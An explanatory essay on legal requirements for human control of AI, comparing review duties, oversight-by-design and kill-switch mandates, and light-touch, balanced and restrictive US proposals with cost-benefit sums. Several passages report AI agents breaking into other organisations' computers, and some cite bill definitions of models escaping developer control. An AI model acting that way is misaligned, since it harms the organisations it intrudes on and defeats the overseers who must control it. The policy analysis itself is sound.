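# Human control requirements in AI law: balanced and restrictive approaches

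## What a legal requirement for human control is

A human control requirement is a legal duty to have a person decide, review, supervise or be able to stop what an AI system does. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face decisions with legal effects that a machine made alone. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies to build certain systems so that people can oversee them. In the United States, *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count by the scholar Ben Green of more than forty government policies that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. This count predates the recent series of bills about very powerful models.

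The usual justification for requiring human control is that people understand the setting in which a system works and can notice harms that the system will miss. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary on the AI Act in the legal newsletter In Principle, traces the duty to a principle of respect for human autonomy in ethics guidelines that an expert group drafted for the European Commission in 2019. It also reports a standing objection that it is doubtful people can properly supervise a system that outperforms them at a task. The strength of this objection depends a good deal on what the law requires the person to do, which varies widely between laws.

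### Strictness is a separate question

Public debate tends to confuse how strict a law is with how much human control it requires. Strictness depends on how much the law forbids, what a company must do before it may sell its product, and what happens to a company that fails to comply. Human control means having a person somewhere between the machine and its effects. A law can be strict and require little human control, or be lenient and require a lot.

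A law can regulate AI strictly without requiring human control. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. But nothing in the institute's summary requires anyone to read a model's answers, approve its actions or monitor it after it passes. A Senate draft also regulates release, by imposing a legal duty of care on AI firms and letting the federal government block models it judges unsafe (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026, announcing plans for a permanent ban on "superintelligence", roughly meaning systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities, which would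 leave no such systems to supervise (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

A human control requirement concerns a person's control over a running system. An official who blocks a release is also a human in control in a loose sense, but that official exercises power over a company before release. The two kinds of control overlap in the emergency order, a binding instruction from a public authority to slow or stop a model that is already in use.

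Georgia's SB 544, a light law with one firm rule on human control, comes close to the reverse case. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the statute expressly permits health insurers to use AI in prior authorization, where an insurer agrees in advance to pay for a treatment. Insurers may use it to automate tasks and let it take part in decisions, but they may not use it to issue a refusal unless a licensed healthcare provider has reviewed and approved that refusal. The firm's summary mentions no test before use and no permit.

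Other legislatures require much the same human control as Georgia's law but add stricter conditions. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* surveys several state laws, including Washington's SB 5395, which allows only licensed professionals to issue refusals on medical grounds and requires annual reporting on refusals in which AI played a part. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes an act dating from January 2025 that requires the professional to be competent in the specific clinical issues and allows state agencies to inspect the software.

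Arguments about control requirements are easier to follow when the question of what a law should cover is kept separate from the question of whether to legislate now. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill that would make developers of advanced AI install an emergency "kill switch", and Senator Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. Kennedy could meet that objection by narrowing the list of models while keeping the switch. Paul also argued that Congress should understand the technology better before it imposes broad requirements. Narrowing the bill would not meet that objection, because it concerns whether to legislate now at all.

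### "Balanced", "restrictive" and "light-touch"

Politicians and companies usually choose words like "balanced" and "restrictive" to win the debate. Kennedy said he wanted to "strike a balance between innovation and public safety", while Paul saw the same bill as an open-ended mandate. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has sent Congress a draft bill based on a framework that aims to guard against the gravest risks "without stifling innovation", according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). On the other side, a White House order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. President Trump later wrote that strongly implemented regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Because supporters of a rule call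 it balanced and opponents call it restrictive or worse, the label is better evidence of the speaker's position than of what the rule requires.

These terms are still useful if they are defined only by what a law requires people to do. Here, a light-touch approach means relying on voluntary commitments and existing law, with few or no new duties for AI. A balanced approach means binding duties limited to the uses or models that legislators judge most dangerous. A restrictive approach means bans, pauses, or a requirement that companies get permission before they develop or release a model. By these definitions, Georgia's insurance law is light-touch, while the institute's testing proposal and the Sanders–Casar ban are restrictive.

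The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois fall in the middle. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* describes them as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic's draft also falls in the middle. It would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably, and soon, cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

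A balanced law is not necessarily a good one, since it can target the wrong models or impose duties that achieve nothing. Kennedy's bill counts as balanced only if it is limited to the most advanced models, and Paul doubted that it was.

### Three kinds of mandate

Human control requirements come in three main kinds. The most familiar requires a person to make or review each decision of a certain type, as Georgia does for refusals of treatment.

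A different kind of mandate concerns the product's design. The company must build the system so that the people supervising it can follow what it is doing, interpret its output, override it and interrupt it. Whether anyone looks at a given output then depends on how the system's users organise their work.

The remaining kind is a duty to keep a shutdown capability, meaning the technical means to slow, restrict or stop a model. The press calls this a "kill switch", as does the title of the main bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes an ability to throttle or suspend as well as shut down, which is broader than the single off button the phrase suggests. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, according to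 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

These mandates differ most clearly in how often the person has to act. A reviewer acts on every case the rule covers, while a supervisor acts when something looks wrong. Someone with a shutdown capability may go years without using it and may never see any of the model's answers.

Engineers and lawyers often describe human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. These terms were already in use in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished weapons that fire only on a human command, weapons that choose targets and fire under an operator who can override them, and weapons with no human input. The European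 Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* brought the terms into civilian policy and added "human-in-command", where a person decides whether and when to use a system. In Principle gives the example of software that sets pay rises. Under human-in-command, a person checks that the results as a whole keep to a set level of parity, without checking each rise.

A duty to review each decision puts a person in the loop. A duty to build a system so that people can supervise it usually leads to a person on the loop, though a cautious customer could use the same product and approve every output. A requirement for shutdown capability is closest to human-in-command.

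The image of a loop is imprecise. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, including many people whom others would place on it. They also show that the answer depends on how one defines the task. An elevator has no human in the loop if the task is to move the car to the requested floor, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger does most of the deciding. Similarly, when a bank's system refuses customers automatically, nobody is in the loop for an individual refusal, but the managers who set the minimum score are involved if the decision includes setting it. A statute that says only "a human must be involved in the decision" lets whoever must comply choose the definition that is easiest to satisfy. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the phrase covers several set-ups that fail in different ways, and that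 UK and EU legal frameworks concentrate on certain ones, which may not achieve what lawmakers want.

Laws also differ in when they require a person to be involved. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Schwemer and Koivisto, Verfassungsblog, 2025) describes EU rules that bring in a person only after a machine has decided. Some provide a person as a backup when an automated decision goes wrong, while the rules for online platforms allow a machine to take down a post and require qualified staff only once the user complains.

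Putting a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human has any influence. Human Rights Watch treated some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the operator might as well have been absent. Crootof and colleagues deliberately left effectiveness out of their definition because laws regularly insert people into automated processes without ensuring that they can do what lawmakers expect of them. Drafters who want the human to have influence therefore ask for meaningful human review, which is review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome. An experienced loan officer with the whole file does not conduct a meaningful review if she has only thirty seconds to read it or if, even with ample time, her manager reverses every departure from the score.

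### Who owes the duty, and how the law words it

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a bank or hospital, which uses the system in its own work. The provider must make oversight possible, because a deployer cannot add a stop function to software it did not write. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, because the provider cannot choose the deployer's staff. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those in a listed sensitive use or a regulated product. American bills mostly use other terms, such as "developer" or "covered entity", but the same distinction applies.

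Legislators can also write the duty as a principle or as a prescriptive rule. A principle states a general aim and leaves companies, regulators and courts to settle its content case by case. A prescriptive rule fixes in advance exactly what someone must do, who must do it or the numerical threshold above which the duty applies. The AI Act's article on oversight contains both. Its general principle is that oversight must be "commensurate with the risks". For systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, it also sets a prescriptive rule that at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can easily check whether two people verified a match, but may have to argue with the company about whether its oversight is commensurate with the risks.

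Numerical thresholds matter most in defining a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use dollar amounts instead. The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Anthropic's framework covers companies that train very large models and have at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research. Such figures become outdated as computing gets cheaper, because an equally capable model can then fall below the threshold. The House bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security revise the definitions every year.

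### A lender and a model company

Two invented companies make these choices easier to compare. The first is a lender that receives 10,000 loan applications a month, or roughly 475 every working day. It uses an AI system bought from a software firm, so the firm is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The lender approves or refuses each applicant mostly on the score the system gives them. A mistake usually harms one person, who may never learn why they were refused, and the lender can often put it right. A duty to review decisions suits this business, but the volume of applications makes it hard to settle whether a person must look at all 10,000 files or only the refusals, and for how long. A duty to be able to switch the system off would be a small burden on the lender, provided it kept enough staff to score applications by hand.

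The other company has trained a frontier model, which it runs on its own computers and sells access to over the internet. In this example, the company is well above both thresholds in the House bill. Customers send the model millions of requests a day, so nobody could approve each answer before it went out. Supervision has to mean watching for patterns of use and stepping in. Because the model stays on the company's computers, the company can cut off one account or all of them. Most of the model's errors are trivial, but legislators worry about rare ones that could do enormous harm.

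If the lender's software supplier builds its scoring product on the hosted model, an order that stops the model also stops the loans. Under the House bill, the measures that the Secretary must consider requiring include a way to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

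## Deciding whether to regulate, and how strictly

Before choosing what kind of human control to require, a legislature has to decide whether AI needs new law. That is still an open question in the United States, where Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the start of December 2026. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Proposals for regulating AI range from voluntary promises by companies to prison terms of up to 20 years.

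### Relying on voluntary commitments

President Trump is the most prominent defender of the light-touch position. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Earlier that month, Axios reported, he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

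Trump's alternative to legislation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

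There is a good case for relying on voluntary commitments and existing law. Companies can rewrite a voluntary commitment within weeks when models change, whereas Congress may take years to amend a statute that defines the wrong thing. Existing law also still applies when AI is involved. Hacking is a crime, and a lender that discriminates breaks the law whether or not it used AI. New rules can also do harm by delaying useful models. If a rule holds back a model that would have helped to find a drug, patients who needed the drug are harmed, though nobody will be able to identify them.

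The administration does not extend this tolerance to the states. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI transparency bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote the bill, and a Utah House committee had approved it without dissent, but the state Senate did not pass it.

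How well the light-touch approach works depends mostly on whether companies keep their promises when doing so is against their interests. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Meta and OpenAI each said in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The senator's office claims that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments.

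OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. But in February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Two cases are not much evidence, though they fit what one would expect, that a company will stop for two weeks after a public embarrassment but is reluctant to promise a long pause while its rivals carry on. A joint accord helps a little, since each signatory knows that the others have made the same promise. It would help more if the signatories could act against one that broke it.

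### Binding duties for the largest developers

The main balanced proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 with two more members from each party. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the sponsors argue that the catastrophic risks come from a handful of companies, so Congress can regulate those companies properly and leave everyone else alone.

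The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks when releasing it, and must tell the government about serious safety incidents. A developer that has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also admit a government-licensed verification organisation, which continuously assesses whether the developer's precautions are good enough. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation per day.

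The accord covers some of the same ground, since it also involves internal controls and outside auditors. So the light-touch and balanced camps disagree more about what happens to careless companies than about what companies should do to be careful. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million over a year, which is more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company that only just reaches the top tier, but less than 1% for one with $50 billion in revenue. For the biggest developers, an injunction or the publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

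Very little of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) concerns human control of a running system, and no one has to approve the model's answers. Human oversight comes up mainly in the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk. That definition includes cyberattacks, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, where the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention" and the harm exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. This gives developers a reason to have people monitor their agents, but they can choose how. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend a model.

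The bill's safety standard deserves more attention than its sponsors give it. The verification organisation asks whether the developer has reduced risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $2 billion a year. On a literal reading, the developer passes even if it could halve the risk for $10 million. A standard that required every precaution worth its cost would also require the developer to spend that $10 million.

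The other is that the government may raise the size thresholds but not lower them. The regulator must take account of improvements in algorithms and hardware, which are usually a reason to lower a threshold. A company that builds a dangerous model cheaply would not be covered by the Act until Congress amended it.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Much of the dispute over the FRONTIER Act has been about preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. A federal ceiling bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal one, while a floor allows stricter rules but not weaker ones.

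The industry has long wanted a ceiling on AI regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House then tried executive action, including a December 2025 order against state AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

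In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state AI laws for three years. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor of state legislation "into a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, 2026). A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposed the freeze. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, who had worked with Obernolte on an earlier task force, said the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

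The July bill is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas tied to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, apply their general laws and set rules for their own agencies. But the July clause has no expiry date, whereas the June freeze would have ended after three years.

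Fiefia's Utah bill, for example, would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would almost certainly override both duties. The Utah bill's child protection plan for chatbots would probably survive under the exception for minors. Its right for whistleblowers to sue is harder to place because it doesn't clearly belong to any of the three areas.

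The clause does not affect most human control requirements. A state could still require a lender to have a person review each refused loan, because the lender uses AI and does not develop it. A state law requiring frontier developers to keep a shutdown capability also seems to fall outside the clause's three areas, which are disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. A court might still strike down that law if it conflicted with a federal emergency order. The word "new" is also ambiguous. Trahan's office names the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, but a lawyer for California could argue that obligations already enacted are not new.

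Supporters of a ceiling argue that companies cannot cope with fifty sets of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, pointed out at a December panel that some state laws require age verification while restricting the personal data a company could use for it. He thinks small businesses suffer most and may withdraw from some states. This is a reasonable worry, but the FRONTIER Act does little about it, because states would still set the rules on minors and on businesses that use AI. The bill would relieve only the few companies that train the largest models, and they can afford to write one safety plan that meets the strictest state's standard.

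Supporters of a floor argue more simply that nobody yet knows which rules work. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said that three years "is a lifetime in AI". Both sides can cite Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against that law, the state replaced it with a version that dropped many safety and testing requirements. Supporters of a floor can see a failed experiment that other states were spared, and opponents can see a reason not to let states experiment on national companies.

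In November Trahan switched to a federal minimum standard, releasing an outline under which more protective state laws would survive. The new version would also require disclosures and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The full text was not yet public at the end of November. The hardest part to draft will be the rule for who decides whether a state law is "more protective". For example, a state law could require incident reports within 15 days but exempt half the developers, making it stricter in one respect and looser in another.

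### A ban and a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think both of these approaches leave the real decision with the companies. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

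Their case concerns human control more directly than the FRONTIER Act does. Supervision works only if the supervisor can understand the system and stop it. The leaders of the AI companies admit that they don't fully understand their models, and in the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. If people cannot reliably control today's models, a law that requires better paperwork about more capable ones offers poor protection, and clear evidence may come too late to act on. Some people in the industry agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

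The ban's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defined it as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A prosecutor could have argued that models already on sale qualified. In the version they introduced, the system must exceed human performance across "most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its general abilities. The change makes the ban easier to defend, but a developer must still predict, before training a model, whether the ban will cover it. With 20 years in prison at stake, a cautious company would stop well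 short of the line, which the sponsors might well regard as a good result.

Casar and Sanders said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, which they now have. Lau and colleagues report incoming majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any AI law in the next two years will therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature, which favours something closer to the FRONTIER Act. Democrats also have not settled how they will proceed. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because they want to protect their own jurisdictions.

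### Ignorance, China and incumbents

People on all sides agree that governments understand frontier AI poorly, but they draw opposite conclusions. When Senator Rand Paul blocked the kill-switch bill, he thought Congress should learn more before imposing broad requirements. Sanders and Casar conclude that companies should stop until someone has learned more. The two sides disagree about whether developers should accept delay or the public should accept risk in the meantime.

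The FRONTIER Act's supporters have a third reply, which seems their best, though it has limits. Much of their bill consists of ways for the government to gather information. A regulator does not need to know how a model works to require a report when it escapes its developer's control. Regulators' ignorance is therefore a weak objection to reporting duties, though a strong one to detailed technical mandates.

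Competition with China is the strongest argument against the restrictive side. If an American law makes companies operating in the United States pause for two years and Chinese developers don't, some of the danger remains, and the United States has less influence over it. Sanders and Casar answer that the government should seek international agreements and use export controls. But their pause would begin at once and end when the new American department had its rules ready, whatever China had done by then. They could have made the pause conditional on an agreement, though it might then never start.

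This objection is much weaker against audits and incident reports, which take up staff time but don't stop anyone from training a model. The American lead also depends on things other than domestic regulation, above all chips. Licensing records showed that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the chip at issue. Anyone who opposes a $1 million audit because of competition with China should probably be concerned about those sales too.

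Regulation may protect the companies it regulates, because compliance has fixed costs that are a smaller share of a large firm's budget. If an audit and safety plan cost $10 million a year, they would take about 0.3% of the budget of a developer spending $3 billion a year, but 20% for one spending $50 million. The FRONTIER Act avoids the worst of this by exempting the smaller firm from those duties. Requiring federal approval carries a greater risk of protecting established companies, because they know the officials and have already been through the process. A pause would protect them even more, because no one could catch up with the leader. If lawmakers adopt the restrictive approach, its supporters will probably have to address incumbents' market power separately.

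### Working out when a mandate pays

These disagreements are easier to locate with a simple sum. A mandate is worth having if the harm it prevents in an average year is greater than its yearly cost:

p × L × r > C

Suppose a harm has probability p of happening in a given year and would cause a loss L. A mandate costs C per year and removes a share r of the risk. For illustration, if C is $200 million, L is $100 billion and r is 0.2, then r × L is $20 billion. C is 1% of that, so the mandate's expected benefit exceeds its cost if p is above 1%.

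Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on each.

| Assumption | Yearly cost C | Loss L | Share removed r | Mandate pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $200 million | $100 billion | 0.2 | 1% |
| The duty is mostly paperwork | $200 million | $100 billion | 0.05 | 4% |
| Half of the risk comes from developers abroad | $200 million | $100 billion | 0.1 | 2% |
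| The duty also slows useful work | $2 billion | $100 billion | 0.2 | 10% |
| A disaster just at the FRONTIER Act's damage threshold | $200 million | $1 billion | 0.2 | 100% |
| A far larger disaster | $200 million | $10 trillion | 0.2 | 0.01% |
| A pause on development | $500 billion | $10 trillion | 0.9 | 5.6% |

Supporters of the light-touch approach mainly dispute C, because they count lost inventions as well as auditors' fees. They also question r, which could be negative if a mandate pushed development towards less careful developers elsewhere. No value of p would then justify the mandate. The balanced camp tries to keep C small by limiting the duties to a few firms, and its case depends on r being more than trivial. Sanders and Casar think that p and L are both very high, and that r is close to zero for anything short of a ban, because a published safety plan does not stop a system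 that nobody can control.

For the lender, the terms can be measured. It handles 120,000 applications a year. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,200 people a year and each loses $2,000. The yearly loss is then $2.4 million, and p is effectively 1. If human review of refusals would catch a fifth of these errors, it is worth $480,000 a year. Reviewing 48,000 refusals for ten minutes each takes 8,000 hours, which at $50 an hour costs $400,000. The benefit exceeds the cost, but at fifteen minutes each, review would cost $600,000, more than it is worth. A regulator could run a six-month trial to find out which figures are right.

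Comparing a rule's cost with the expected loss it prevents works poorly for an irreversible catastrophe, because there is no track record from which to estimate the probability and the size of the loss dominates the calculation. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules. The death of 340 million Americans would therefore be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, and the benefits of the $200 million mandate would exceed its cost if the yearly chance of that loss were above about one in 3.4 million. No one can distinguish a probability that small from zero. Almost any precaution therefore passes the test, and so does the opposite policy if someone can imagine a one-in-a-million chance that the precaution backfires.

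The sum also averages losses over many years. This works for loan errors, because good years offset bad ones, but a civilisation destroyed in year twelve gets no benefit from years thirteen to thirty. If the risk of disaster is a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster over thirty years is about 26%. A mandate that removes a fifth of the risk lowers this to about 21%, which easily passes the break-even test but leaves most of the danger in place. A balanced law that looks sensible is therefore not enough for someone who believes the 1% figure and thinks the disaster would be final.

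Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when one choice cannot be undone and better information is coming, keeping the other choice open has a value that an ordinary expected-value calculation leaves out. Their example was building on unspoiled land. A pause looks like leaving the land alone, because Congress can lift it later. But some losses from a pause would also be permanent, including a lost lead over a rival state and the deaths of people whom faster science would have saved. The argument supports a pause only to the extent that these losses are easier to undo than the disaster, and that people learn something useful while the pause lasts.

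### What regulation has cost so far

The state frontier laws are too recent for anyone to have measured much of their effect on innovation. The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, and it suggests that regulation can hinder innovation.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Many of the apps that left were presumably no great loss, but developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so fewer new apps mean fewer successful ones. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated the long-run loss to consumers at about a third of what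 they gain from apps. They did not estimate the value of the privacy that users gained.

Investment seems to have fallen too. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, found that after the GDPR, weekly deals for EU technology start-ups fell by 17.6% and the average deal size by 39.6%, relative to start-ups in the United States. There are two reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. The paper covers only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strict regulators would be. And if some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the gap grew by more than Europe lost.

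Rules may also favour incumbents. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 popular websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU residents fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. These effects had mostly faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

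The privacy studies apply well to some AI laws and poorly to others. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a two-person app studio. A law like the EU AI Act, which covers every supplier of loan-scoring software, is similarly broad, so some small suppliers will probably give up. The FRONTIER Act would directly cover perhaps a dozen firms, none of them small, so the studies are little help in estimating its cost, which would depend on whether audits delay releases. They would be more relevant to a federal approval system that covered many developers.

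The one recent estimate for American AI law comes from an interested party. Trevor Wagener, chief economist at the CCIA, calculated in November 2025 that federal preemption of state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the result depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which he assumed and did not measure. The total is $60 billion a year over ten years. If state laws cost that much, the calculation above could never come out in their favour at the starting values of L and r. But the estimate covers all state AI laws together, including hundreds of bills unrelated to catastrophe, so it can't be used to judge a narrow one.

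Official estimates for the EU AI Act are far lower. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's price. These were forecasts for a typical system, made before the Act's text was final. When the Commission proposed a package to simplify digital rules in November 2025, it claimed savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure also covers changes to data, privacy and cybersecurity rules. The AI part of the package, which postponed the high-risk duties, became law only in July 2026, so the savings are still a forecast.

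The 2021 assessment also estimated that human oversight would cost the organisation using the system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. This is low for a business like the lender. If a qualified employee costs €40 an hour, €8,000 buys 200 hours a year, or six seconds for each of the lender's 120,000 applications. The estimate makes sense if someone checks the system's overall results once or twice a week. Having staff read every file would cost many times more.

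## Choosing between general principles and detailed rules

A mandate's cost and effectiveness also depend on whether the legislature writes it as a general principle or a detailed rule.

### What each kind of law costs

The usual economic account of this choice, *Rules Versus Standards* by the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), compares rules and principles by who works out what the law requires, and when. With a rule, lawmakers do that work once, before anyone acts. With a principle, companies do some of it each time they decide how to behave, and a regulator or judge does the rest afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to apply. Kaplow calls principles "standards", but below, "standard" means only a technical document, as it does in EU law.

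The trade-off gives a simple threshold. If a rule costs F more to write than a principle and saves s each time someone has to apply the law, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases N satisfies:

N > F / s

Suppose a detailed rule on reviewing loan refusals costs $10 million more to write than a general principle, because the regulator must study how lenders work and test its draft on a few of them. If the rule then saves $2,000 per case, mostly in lawyers' time, it is cheaper overall when there are more than 5,000 cases.

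A case here is an occasion when someone needs to know what the duty means, such as a lender designing its review process or an inspector judging it, rather than an individual loan application. If 3,000 lenders each face the question once a year, the rule pays for itself in 20 months. If a duty covers only a dozen developers of frontier models, and each faces the question four times a year, reaching 5,000 cases takes over a century. Having few cases tends to favour principles, but legal questions about frontier models also cost far more to answer, so the number of companies doesn't settle the choice by itself. If a rule saved $200,000 per case, the threshold would fall to 50 cases, which the dozen developers would reach in just over a year.

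Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law if they can cheaply find out how it applies to something they plan to do. A small lender will read a one-line rule, but it may guess at the meaning of a principle if the alternative is a $20,000 legal opinion. Because more companies will comply with a rule, it can be worth writing even below the threshold.

He also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. "Review every refusal" is a very simple rule. A more detailed rule could require review only where the score falls within 20 points of the minimum and the applicant asked for more than $5,000. A principle can also become very detailed after twenty years of court decisions. Critics of "detailed rules" sometimes object only to the detail and would accept a simpler rule.

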